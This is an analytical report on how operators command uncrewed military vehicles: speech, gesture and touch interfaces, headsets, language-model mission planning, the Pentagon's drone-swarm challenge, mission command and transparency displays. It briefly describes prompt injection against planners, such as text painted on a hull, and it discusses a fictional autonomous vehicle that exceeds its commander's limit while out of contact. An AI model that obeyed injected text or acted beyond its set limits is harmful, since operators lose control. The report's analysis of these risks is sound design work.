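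Gestures are silent, and people can make them without looking at a screen, but they occupy at least one hand. An ordinary camera needs light and an unobstructed view to recognize them. Thick gloves change the outline of a hand, and a soldier who waves away an insect may send a command by accident. Gestures make the most sense where the alternatives are worst, such as underwater, where communication is very limited. Strachan describes research on hand signals that divers can use to tell an underwater vehicle to move, survey or hold its position.

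Most touch screens have a grid of electrodes under the glass that detects the small electrical change a fingertip causes. Ordinary gloves block that change, and rain can cause a similar one. The operator needs at least one hand to use the screen and, for most tasks, has to look at it, and its light can be visible at night. But a touch screen displays the available commands and lets the operator point at a place on a map, which is quicker than describing it.

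Vibration usually carries messages from machine to person. Small motors in a belt or vest vibrate against the skin. The position of a buzz can indicate direction, and its rhythm urgency. This works in darkness and in noise, and an enemy cannot see or hear it from a distance. It also reduces some of the operator's visual workload. The Defense Science Board reported active research on displays that use several senses, because designers tended to put everything on the operator's screen. But vibration carries very little information. A buzz on the left hip can signal that the boat has stopped, but hardly that seaweed has blocked its cooling intake. Heavy clothing, physical effort or a rough ride can prevent the operator from feeling it at all.

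### What a small error rate does to an order

Speech recognisers usually come with a per-word accuracy figure, which overstates how well they take orders. Suppose the operator says, "Boat two, search north of the lighthouse until sixteen hundred." If the software gets each of those ten words right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets the whole order right is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent.

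The usual safeguard is a read-back, in which the machine repeats the order before acting on it. If the operator catches nine faulty orders in ten, about 1.8 percent of all orders still contain an unnoticed error. The table shows how quickly these figures change with accuracy and length.

| Accuracy per word | Three-word order intact | Ten-word order intact | Ten-word order wrong and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
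| 95% | 86% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 0.5% |

Read-back also takes time, because the operator has to listen to each one, even when it is correct. At 98 percent accuracy the operator has to repeat about 16 orders in 100, and some of the repeats will go wrong too, so each order takes about 1.2 attempts on average.

Real errors cluster. A burst of gunfire can obscure half a sentence and leave the next ten orders untouched. For the same accuracy per word, clustering lets more orders arrive intact and makes the damaged ones easier to spot. The dangerous errors leave a sentence that still makes sense. If the software takes "sixteen" for "fifteen", the boat returns an hour early, and nothing in the read-back sounds strange. Operators who have heard fifty correct read-backs may also stop listening closely. If they catch only half of the faulty orders, about 9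 percent of ten-word orders are accepted with errors.

Short orders from a small vocabulary are much safer. A display can also show the recognised order as text or as a line on a map, though the operator has to look at it. Neither measure protects against errors in which the system transcribes every word correctly but gets the meaning of the sentence wrong.

### Voice and gesture against manual controls

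Chandarana and colleagues compared three ways of building a flight path for a drone out of the twelve movements. All the participants were employees of a research centre. Fourteen used speech and 13 used gestures, and everyone also used a mouse and a drop-down menu. Each person built three paths of three segments each. The mouse was the fastest method and also the most accurate:

| Method | Segments correct, path A | Path B | Path C |
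|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 97.6% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Speech | 95.2% | 69.1% | 92.9% |
| Gesture | 87.2% | 71.8% | 64.1% |

Averaged over the three paths, about 86 percent of segments were correct with speech and 74 percent with gesture. The same multiplication used for words gives about a 63 percent chance of getting a three-segment path entirely right with speech and 41 percent with gesture. Participants made some of the errors themselves, and most of the gesture errors arose because people had to move at a set moment after an on-screen prompt, which a better design could fix. Speech also had the advantage of a quiet room and a vocabulary of only ten words, including "yes" and "no".

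Speech also does badly when the task is to move something around. In *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*, Baber, Morin and colleagues (2011) had students (16 or 17; the paper gives both numbers) manage the cameras on one simulated aircraft and one simulated ground vehicle. The students searched for numbered cubes, classified each as odd or even, and responded to warnings about the vehicles. They used a gamepad, speech, and then whichever of the two they chose. Performance was worst with speech alone, including the slowest responses to warnings.

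The test design made this more likely, because each command moved the camera by a fixed step, so a long turn meant repeating the command several times. But the underlying problem would remain even with a better speech recogniser. Operators can make a continuous movement by hand and stop when the picture looks right, but with speech they have to put that movement into words and wait.

Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018) later found the same weakness in a task closer to supervisory control. In *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, participants acted as a mission commander in a Black Hawk helicopter, supervising two simulated helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone. They classified photographs from the drones, watched for instrument warnings and answered the radio. Participants did better on every task with a touch screen, or with touch and voice together,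 than with voice alone. They also reported lower workload and better situation awareness. Levulis and colleagues urged caution about voice control where users share communication channels. Users do so in most military vehicles, and a commander cannot talk to a drone and another helicopter at the same time.

*Scalability of robotic controllers* (Pettitt, Redden and Carstens, 2009) reports an Army test of speech control for soldiers moving about outdoors. The 21 enlisted soldiers controlled a robot either by speech or with a mouse worn on the wrist. According to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, they were slower with speech on the manoeuvre course, under both low and high workload, because they had to repeat some commands. Better speech recognition can remove that cause, so the result is weaker evidence about speech control today than the difficulty with continuous movement is.

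Body movement has a mixed record for direct steering. In *OmniRace* (2024), beginners flew a racing drone round a course in an average of 135 seconds with hand gestures and 199 seconds with a remote controller. Intermediate pilots were faster with the controller, at 59 seconds against 71. Participants overall found gestures less demanding. But in *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control* (2023), all 12 participants reported a higher workload when steering with body poses than with a remote controller, and ten got through a maze faster with the controller. They were mostly young male students, and many had probably grown up with joysticks. In *A New Exocentric Metaphor for Complex Path Following to Control a UAV* (2020), eight people completed short flights in an average of 5.1 seconds with a mixed-reality display and 6.8 seconds with a joystick.

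These are small studies of different devices, but they suggest that gestures are easier to learn than a joystick and that practice can reverse the advantage. Armed forces train their operators, so practised pilots' times are the better guide for them. Steering speed also matters less when the vehicle steers itself. The operator with four vehicles needs orders to get through quickly and correctly, and the mouse and touch screen have better results on that measure.

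### Dividing the work between voice and hand

Operators can combine channels. When the students in the experiment by Baber and colleagues could use both a gamepad and voice, 13 of 17 moved the camera with the gamepad and classified targets by voice. Responses to warnings were also faster than with either method alone. The combined condition always came last, so practice may explain some of the gain, although the students' performance had levelled off early in each condition.

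Baber and colleagues explained the division by the nature of the tasks. Pointing a camera is a spatial task, which suits the hands, while choosing between "odd" and "even" is a categorical one, which suits speech and lets people keep hold of the controls. The same paper cites an experiment by Draper and colleagues in which people entered data while steering a vehicle by hand. Speaking the data interfered less with the steering than entering it manually did. This is probably the best experimental evidence for using speech as a second channel when the hands are busy.

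At Fort Benning, soldiers from the Army's Officer Candidate School tested the in-ear microphone on the bomb disposal version of the PackBot, a small tracked robot. They could give spoken commands while steering with the hand controller. *Field experiments using SPEAR* set out to measure how long the soldiers took at each station and how much mental effort they needed, and to collect their opinions. Strachan also describes the Army's later Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which lets soldiers and robots hold a two-way conversation, and work at the Naval Research Laboratory that combines language with gesture, touch and visual displays.

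An operator can also combine gesture and speech in a single order. Chandarana and colleagues noticed that a spiral is easier to draw by hand than to describe aloud, while a height such as "40 metres" is easier to say. In a follow-up interface by Chandarana, Meszaros and colleagues, users gestured the general shape of each segment and also used speech. On the coast, the operator could circle a cove on the map with a finger and say "search here, boat two". The spoken part is then four words instead of ten, and the location, which is the riskiest part of the order, does not depend on speech recognition.

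### What soldiers found when they wore the display

A headset is meant to let the wearer see information without looking down at a screen. It places text and symbols over the wearer's view and uses motion sensors and cameras to keep them aligned as the head turns. Anduril, a maker of military technology, presented its EagleEye headset to Task & Purpose as a way for a soldier to see a drone's video or the position of a friendly unit while keeping both hands on a rifle. The headset is mainly a display, so the wearer still needs buttons, speech or gestures to give orders.

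The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was the largest attempt to build such a headset. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) traces it to a 2018 agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Microsoft adapted its commercial HoloLens headset, adding thermal and low-light sensors, a body-worn computer, a radio and a link to the soldier's weapon sight.

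In May and June 2022, an infantry company tested the IVAS 1.0 headset at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their usual equipment, and fired on three ranges with each. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* that the company accomplished its missions more successfully with its usual equipment. On the range where soldiers worked in pairs, they hit fewer targets and engaged targets more slowly with IVAS.

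Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, headache, nausea or neck strain. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), more than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours, a small part of a 72-hour mission. The soldiers also complained of poor low-light and peripheral vision, unreliable equipment and difficulty telling friend from foe. Engadget's *Microsoft's HoloLens headsets are giving US Army testers nausea* added that the display's glow could reveal a soldier's position from long distances.

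The trial compared only three missions, so it is weak evidence of how much the headset worsened the company's performance, and DOT&E later stated that it could not determine the system's operational effectiveness from the trial. The symptoms and the shooting results are stronger evidence, and they show why a channel needs testing on the people who will wear it. In theory IVAS freed the hands and kept the head up, but in use it took away some of the vision, comfort and concealment that soldiers already had.

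A 2022 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the Army had not defined suitable measures of user acceptance for its IVAS headset. Version 1.2 had a new shape and a slightly narrower field of view, 60 degrees instead of 70. The Army cancelled that version's operational assessment in April 2025, according to DOT&E, and decided not to field any version. Nearly 10,000 headsets will stay in storage, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).

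The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, addresses many of the complaints. Anduril, one of its contractors, replaced the bulky headset with glasses that it developed with Meta and Oakley. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that the display weighs about 110 grams. The unpopular buttons have given way to a dial that the wearer turns and presses. A short press brings up brief information, a long press brings up more detail, and the wearer can clear the view immediately. Some functions that used to take about 21 clicks now take two.

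For night use, the first version has a bar of sensors that folds down over the glasses. Anduril does not think this is the right design and plans a digital night-vision display with a field of view about 70 percent wider than current equipment. All these figures come from the company. Army Rangers tried the first version in the summer of 2026, but by mid-August the Army had not cleared their comments for release.

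A rival company, Rivet, has delivered 70 prototypes of its own glasses. In *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Military Times, 2026), its chief executive says soldiers should eventually be able to direct drones through the glasses "in common language, not command language", though this remains an aim. Controlling drones this way would also make a security failure more serious. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who took over such a device could distort what its wearer sees or gain command of the drones.

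### An hour with a tablet and a Black Hawk

In August 2025, at the exercise Northern Strike in Michigan, a National Guard sergeant directed an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter with a handheld touch-screen tablet after less than an hour of training. Lockheed Martin (2025), whose subsidiary Sikorsky makes the aircraft, called the sergeant the first soldier to plan, command and carry out its missions independently, since only test pilots and engineers had controlled it before. The sergeant sent the helicopter to a location 70 nautical miles away and commanded several precise airdrops. Military Times' *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour* (2025) adds that the sergeant had no background in aviation and also used the helicopter to move a 2,900-pound water trailer slung beneath it.

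The demonstration proves that this is possible with an aircraft that normally takes two trained pilots, but a single success is very little evidence of how often it would work. If only one novice in 20 could learn the job in an hour, a trial with one novice would still succeed 5 percent of the time, so one success rules out little beyond success rates below 5 percent. The company chose what to report, and nobody ran the same missions with another interface for comparison. Murray's *Regular soldier flies remote-control Black Hawk chopper* reports that a standby pilot was also aboard for safety. An hour may be enough to learn how to send a helicopter somewhere but far too little to learn how to handle an engine failure on the way.

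The sergeant could learn quickly largely because of the autonomy, not the tablet. The software flew the aircraft, so the sergeant only had to decide where it should go and what it should drop. Learning to balance the aircraft by touch screen would have taken much longer.

### Commands that nobody can see

A tablet menu also shows its user the available commands. Critics of "natural" controls argue that speech and gesture do not, so a soldier has to remember whether the boat can anchor, tow or follow another vessel, or try a command that may not work.

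The experiment by Chandarana and colleagues supports this. Its speech interface displayed the same list of twelve movements as the mouse interface, and participants kept a printed copy beside them throughout. If people needed reminders of twelve simple movements in a quiet room, soldiers under fire will not reliably recall a hundred.

Army researchers have tried to avoid the problem by letting soldiers use any wording. In Federal News Network's *Army seeks a way for soldiers to team up with robots*, one of them said that soldiers would not have to memorise instructions or read a manual. They would still need to know what the machine can do, and they may find it harder to notice what they don't know, because software that accepts every sentence seems able to do everything. A useful reply to an impossible order would therefore name the nearest thing the vehicle can do, such as circling a point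 when it cannot hover. Soldiers could learn the vehicle's limits from these replies, though each would require an exchange they may not have time for.

The experiments mostly support the Defense Science Board's concession that graphical screens often work better than language. But most of them tested speech where it has the least to offer, with people sitting at a desk in a quiet room with both hands free, and the older ones used recognisers far worse than modern software. Touch is the sensible default for planning a mission, with speech for short orders when the hands are busy. To find out whether speech deserves a larger role, the Army would have to test a current recogniser and a tablet with soldiers on a night patrol, while they are holding weapons and hearing radio traffic. The test would have to record wrong orders as well as the time taken.

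## Turning a commander's intent into a plan machines can carry out

Suppose fog has left the aircraft unable to see, so at 14:30 the operator on the coast tells the uncrewed boat, "Search the cove past the lighthouse, stay 200 metres off the rocks, and be back at the slipway by four. Tell me if you find anything." A local fisherman could set off at once, but the boat's autopilot accepts only positions, speeds and times. The software that supplies them can misinterpret the order even if the speech recogniser gets every word right.

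### From a sentence to a task

The software first has to connect the operator's words with real places and objects, which researchers call language grounding. A phrase like "the cove past the lighthouse" can be ambiguous, since the chart may show two lighthouses, one of them disused. Its meaning also depends on the boat's position. If the boat is south of the lighthouse, the cove past it lies to the north, but if the boat has drifted north of the lighthouse since the operator last looked, the software may pick a cove to the south. It finds a cove either way, so the operator gets no warning that it has picked the wrong one.

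The software could prompt the operator to clarify, but constant questions would use up the attention the operator was trying to save. The rule for deciding when to check a machine's report also applies here. Suppose searching the wrong cove wastes 60 minutes and a question takes ten seconds. If the software gives its best candidate a 70 percent chance of being right, going ahead without a question wastes an average of 18 minutes (0.3 × 60), so the software should prompt the operator. At 99.9 percent, the average loss is under four seconds, which is less time than the question would take. This rule works only if the software's estimates of its own accuracy are sound.

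The order also gives no speed and no spacing for the search lines, and it doesn't define "anything", which cannot include every lobster pot. The software has to fill these gaps, because nobody could work with a machine that needed every detail. It can take missing values from standing orders or the operator's earlier missions, or it can guess. The danger is that an invented value can look like an instruction. Strachan warns that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, tend to fill gaps and make assumptions. For example, a model might set the search lines 200 metres apart merely because the number 200 appears in the order.

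The result of this stage is a structured task, a form with a fixed field for each thing the planner has to know. For the cove it might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Search an area | Operator |
| Area | North cove, 0.6 square kilometres of water | Chart, from "the cove past the lighthouse" |
| Distance from rocks | At least 200 metres | Operator |
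| Speed | 4 metres per second | Standing orders |
| Spacing of search lines | 80 metres | Camera's range in fog |
| Latest return | 16:00 local time | Operator |
| Report | Any craft longer than 2 metres | Software's guess |

Because the form records where each value came from, the operator can concentrate on the guesses. But if the form had no field for the distance from the rocks, the software might drop that part of the order, and every later step would proceed without it. Designers can guard against this by making the software match each phrase of the order to a field and report any phrase it can't match.

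### Checking the plan and approving it

Before the boat moves, ordinary software can check the task against the boat's limits. Search time is roughly the area divided by the product of the boat's speed and the spacing between search lines. For the cove, that is 600,000 ÷ (4 × 80) seconds, or about 31 minutes. If the cove is eight kilometres from the slipway, the round trip adds 67 minutes. The boat would return at 16:08, eight minutes late.

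With the invented spacing of 200 metres, the search would take only 12.5 minutes and the boat would be home before 15:50. But in the fog, the camera detects a small boat only within 40 metres on either side, so this plan would leave a strip 120 metres wide unsearched between adjacent lines. The check would still pass this plan and reject the good one, because the check takes the values in the task as given.

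A more basic fault is that both plans would probably miss the boat the operator is looking for. It landed overnight, so it is probably on the shore, where the camera cannot see it from 200 metres out. The fisherman would have pointed this out. The software can flag it only if the task includes the purpose of the search and the check compares that purpose with what the camera will cover.

A read-back made from the transcript does not help with any of these mistakes. The operator hears "the cove past the lighthouse", recognises the words and agrees, whichever cove the software selected. So the read-back has to come from the structured task, such as "north cove, lines 80 metres apart, back at 16:08". A short sentence can add the values the software guessed.

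The operator can then approve the plan, relax the deadline or send the ground vehicle to look at the shore instead. Approval has to apply to one version of the plan, because if the planner recalculates afterwards to allow for the tide, the boat may carry out a plan that nobody has seen. Software can prevent this by locking the approved task and changing details only within limits the operator has accepted, such as ten minutes either way.

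### Execution and replanning

Software can be wrong about whether a job is finished. Suppose the boat follows every search line, but spray covers the camera for ten minutes. Software that counts completed lines will report that the cove is clear, unless it also records which water the camera viewed and sends the boat back over the rest.

Plans can also become unworkable when conditions change. If the boat finds fishing nets across the mouth of the cove, the planner has to look for another way in. The new route may pass within 50 metres of the rocks if the planner stored the 200-metre clearance as part of the old route instead of as a limit on every route. A constraint that was correctly translated, checked and approved can still be lost during replanning, often when the boat is out of contact.

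Experiments suggest that people and planning software are good at different parts of replanning. Cummings, How and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, had people guide the planning software for a network of uncrewed vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. Such software can be brittle when something unexpected happens, and human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 percent, though the usual gain may have been much smaller. Guidance did not significantly improve performance on tasks that needed precise and rapid calculation. On the coast, this would mean the operator decides whether the cove is still worth searching and the software works out the new lines.

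### Calling plays

An operator can avoid much of this interpretation by choosing from routines that designers have prepared in advance. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, modelled the idea on a sports team's playbook. A short call can direct a whole team because the players already know the play. The operator calls a play such as "search area", gives a location and changes any unsuitable settings.

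The operator and the software need a shared hierarchical model of the task. If the task is to search a cove, that goal sits at the top. The level below contains the journey out, the search itself, the reports and the journey home, and each of these breaks down into smaller actions. The operator can delegate the whole task or fix one part, perhaps by drawing the route by hand, and leave the rest to the software. Miller and Parasuraman described a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions, and suggested that this flexibility could improve performance while keeping the operator's workload manageable.

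Three experiments in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) gave the idea some early support. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They called plays, steered the robots by setting waypoints, or did both. Plays are well suited to a game with simple rules, though, because designers can foresee most of what will happen.

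The Air Force Research Laboratory later led the development of IMPACT, after which the Allied IMPACT control system is named. Its operators defended a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. An operator chose a play and a location, and the software selected the vehicles, planned their routes and recommended courses of action. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) reported in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that operators could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles this way. The base-defense task is closer to the coastal search than capture the flag is, though the results have the usual limits of a simulation.

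Plays are also easier to test than sentences, because nobody can list all the sentences an operator might say. Twenty plays, each with five settings that can take four values, allow 20 × 4^5, or 20,480, combinations. A computer can simulate all of those in advance, though not in every kind of weather.

Plays work poorly for missions that nobody foresaw. If the list has no play for following a boat upriver at night without being seen, the operator has to assemble one from smaller actions or settle for one that nearly fits. Plays also reflect their writers' assumptions, so a "search area" play may use search lines spaced for clear weather.

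### Language models as mission planners

A language model lets the operator describe a mission that isn't on a preset list. Strachan names two research systems that do this for underwater vehicles, Word2Wave from the University of Florida and OceanChat from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame. Both use language models to turn instructions in ordinary language into structured mission plans.

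Strachan also lists ways such planners can fail. Small differences in phrasing can change the meaning of an order. Language models can reason poorly about time and produce instructions that do not fit the physical world. They also give an enemy a new way to attack, called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. For instance, someone might paint a sentence on a hull where the boat's camera will pick it up. Strachan therefore wants any authority that commanders delegate to be explicit, limited and reversible, rather than inferred by the software.

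Newer models will probably make some of these mistakes less often. But if an order could refer to either of two coves and nothing on record shows which one the operator meant, even an excellent model can only guess or ask. A test with only clear orders rewards a model for never asking, so tests of mission planners should also include ambiguous and impossible orders, for which the right response is a question or a refusal.

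A success rate also depends on whether testers count all valid plans or only those that match what the operator meant. A valid plan, one the vehicle can read and execute, can still send the boat to the wrong cove. If a planner produced what the operator meant 95 percent of the time, an operator who gave 40 orders a day would get two wrong plans a day. If checks and read-backs caught four in five of them, a wrong plan would still reach a vehicle every two or three days. That may be tolerable in an unarmed search, but it would be hard to defend if the vehicle carried weapons.

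Designers can combine the two methods by having the language model pick a play and fill in its settings, which ordinary software then checks. Operators can phrase orders as they like, and the model's only possible errors are a wrong play or a wrong value, both of which a good read-back shows. However, the system can't carry out missions outside the playbook unless the model is allowed to chain plays together, which brings back some of the difficulty of testing.

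### The Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a whole fleet of vehicles, whatever their make. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced the competition in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) and ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Frank Donovan, the general in charge of the group, wanted commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He added that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

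The group had taken over from Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small drones quickly, after Replicator missed a key delivery goal. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) described the larger problem as making drones useful to commanders who cannot spare a soldier for each one. The Navy had held swarm events for more than a decade, but one used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another relied on choreographed flight.

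Companies had until 25 January to apply, and Breaking Defense reported that those selected had to be ready for the first round of testing within ten days. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a planned six-month competition with five phases. Companies that failed a phase would be eliminated, while the best could move straight into contracts for large-scale use. The first phase involved only software, with real vehicles to follow. Later phases called for sharing information about targets and, finally, for "launch to termination".

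The sample orders that the Pentagon gave to companies vary in difficulty. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" describes a formation, which software can calculate. Another requires vehicles to hold position and conserve battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". In a strong current, a boat must use its battery to hold position, so the software needs a rule for which takes priority, as well as a definition of a threat. Strachan quotes a third order, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". If the vessel's radar can detect the boat at 20 kilometres, the boat cannot obey both parts of the order.

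The guidance also required the software to work when jamming or terrain interrupted the radio link. It also had to show operators realistic information about communications and the vehicles' behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is well chosen, because a cancel button that still looks active ten minutes after the boat has lost contact would mislead the operator more than having no button. According to AI Spectrum India, companies also had to convert speech into a universal command format, select actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs for later review. If that account is right, the challenge called for combining plays with free-form language.

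At least two of the successful bids included technology from OpenAI. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company had made no bid of its own, but two of its partners had included its open model in theirs. The defence contractor Applied Intuition led one of these bids, with Sierra Nevada Corporation integrating the system and Noda AI supplying the software to control the drones. People familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

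Some defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translating orders. This limit is sensible but protects less than it seems to, because translating an order includes deciding which cove the operator meant and what to do about the missing values. With an armed vehicle, it also includes deciding which ship "that vessel" refers to. A model with no authority over targets could still pass on the wrong target unless the operator sees the chosen vessel on a map or in an image before the vehicle acts.

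Google left the competition on 11 February, after the Pentagon accepted its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which carries a fuller text of the story, adds that the official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. The order of events suggests that the review mattered but does not prove that it was decisive. Palantir and xAI were also picked to compete. Anthropic applied after judging that its proposal did not cross its own red lines on fully autonomous weapons, but it was not selected.

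On 19 November 2026 the War Department announced that it was moving ahead with the programme. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that evaluators had tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles. By then the planned six months had passed, but the results were not public. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department promised to release them when the challenge is complete. Until the results are released, outsiders cannot tell how often any entry carried out an order as the operator meant it. The most useful figures would be how many wrong plans operators approved and how often the software asked a question when it should have.

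### A plan for a Navy aircraft

The Navy has demonstrated the later part of the process, in which a vehicle receives and carries out a finished plan. At the Gray Flag exercise in California in September 2026, it used an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed aircraft, to stand in for future autonomous ones. Military Times reported that a Navy planning team specified what the aircraft should do and when, then sent it the plan, and the aircraft followed it (Ceder, 2026).

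The demonstration tested Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, a feature that connects the way Navy operators plan missions today with the way autonomous aircraft will execute them. That could matter as much as a conversational interface, because the Navy wants these aircraft to take part in larger battle plans. An aircraft that needed a separate plan in its own format would add to the planners' work and create another point where a constraint could be lost. The demonstration avoided the ambiguities of spoken orders by starting from a written mission plan. It showed that the aircraft could receive and execute the plan, but Ceder reports no measurements of how reliably this worked or what happened when conditions changed.

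### Command in place of control

Better planning software raises the question of how closely a person should direct a machine after giving an order. Debates about autonomous weapons have long centred on "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) define this as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They note that most definitions also require training, thorough testing and clear accountability.

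Hepworth and colleagues consider this unworkable in much of modern war. Constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. Armies already assign responsibility through command, which does not require an officer to watch a subordinate's every action. They therefore want forces to extend mission command to machines. In mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it.

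A fictional evacuation illustrates the proposal. A soldier needs surgery, and air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander gives the job to an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if leaving the route will add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints before it leaves.

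On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. It makes this decision itself because slowing down adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour will add 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour without waiting. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action that serves the commander's purpose. But the vehicle also went beyond a limit the commander had set. The order covered a long detour, but not one without a radio link. The casualty was stable, so going back a short way to regain contact might also have been reasonable. The commander later approved the detour, but that does not establish whether the vehicle had good grounds when it acted.

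One more sentence in the order would have removed the doubt: "If you cannot reach me, accept a delay of up to 10 percent." By setting limits, reporting rules and fallbacks like this one, the commander exercises control in advance. Command and control therefore differ less in practice than their names suggest. They differ in when the commander makes the decisions and how much he or she has to foresee.

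The main objection to the proposal is that mission command depends on a subordinate who understands the commander. Human subordinates gain that understanding from training, a common culture and experience of working together. Hepworth and colleagues discuss a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, in which Bunker concluded that mutual trust does not apply to machines. Bunker found that accepting risk clearly does apply, and reached a mixed verdict on shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and initiative.

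Hepworth and colleagues change the four mixed verdicts to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They argue that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but it can have a functional model of the objectives and constraints, and the commander can develop confidence in that model. They support the change by citing recent advances in AI and the evacuation. The evacuation is weak support because the vehicle is fictional and its decisions are invented. They also concede that shared understanding between people and machines is an open research problem. Researchers have measured it only in people, and nobody has yet defined what it would mean for a machine.

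People may also credit a machine with understanding it lacks. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its algorithm weighs familiar data. The soldiers could easily mistake this for affection and treat the vehicle like a military dog. A commander who similarly overestimated how well a vehicle understood the mission might give it too much freedom.

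A functional model may well be enough for narrow jobs. Taking a casualty to hospital has one clear purpose, and designers can list most of the things that threaten it. Searching the cove is harder, though it seems simpler. The fisherman could see that staying 200 metres off the rocks would defeat the search because he knew what the operator was looking for and where people hide boats, neither of which was in the order.

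Under the proposal, the commander remains accountable for the result, which is fair only if the commander can predict what the machine will do with an order. Armed forces could test this by giving the same order to the software and to a group of experienced officers, interrupting the mission with the same surprises, cutting the radio link and comparing the decisions. If the software's decisions matched the officers' about as often as the officers' decisions matched each other, and the mismatches did no more harm than those among the officers, a commander would have grounds to delegate that kind of mission. If not, the order would need tighter limits or the vehicle would have to wait for further instructions.

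## Showing what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects next

A vehicle's commander has to be able to see what it does within its limits, however tight they are. Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows a system's state, goals, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. The Defense Science Board listed much of this among the interfaces that were missing in 2012. Researchers have since defined what a transparent display should contain and tested such displays in experiments. The displays usually helped people choose between plans, but were less help in catching the machine's mistakes than designers had hoped.

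### Three levels of information

Many of the military experiments rest on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, published for the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent here is a robot or a piece of software that pursues a goal with some independence. The model starts from Endsley's theory of situation awareness and lists what a display should show about the agent to support each of its three stages, perception, understanding and anticipation:

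- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator in a hurry, who may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

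If a display shows that a machine is unreliable, trust in it should fall to stay calibrated, so Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make people trust every machine more. They also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, because the operator has to read it. A display can offset some of that work by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do mentally, such as working out when a vehicle will be back.

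### One recommendation at all three levels

On the coast, the boat that landed overnight is probably ashore, out of view of the uncrewed boat's camera. Suppose that at 14:35 the planning software therefore recommends sending the ground vehicle to the north cove instead. A full display would contain the following:

| Level | What the display shows | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State and goal | Ground vehicle at the slipway, battery at 80 percent. Proposed task: drive the coast track and search the shore of the north cove. | Is this the right vehicle, cove and route? |
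| 2. Reasons | The target landed overnight, so it is probably ashore. The uncrewed boat has to stay 200 metres off the rocks, and its camera sees 40 metres in fog. The ground vehicle can pass within 20 metres of the high-water line. Deadline: 16:00. | Are these facts true, and is anything missing? |
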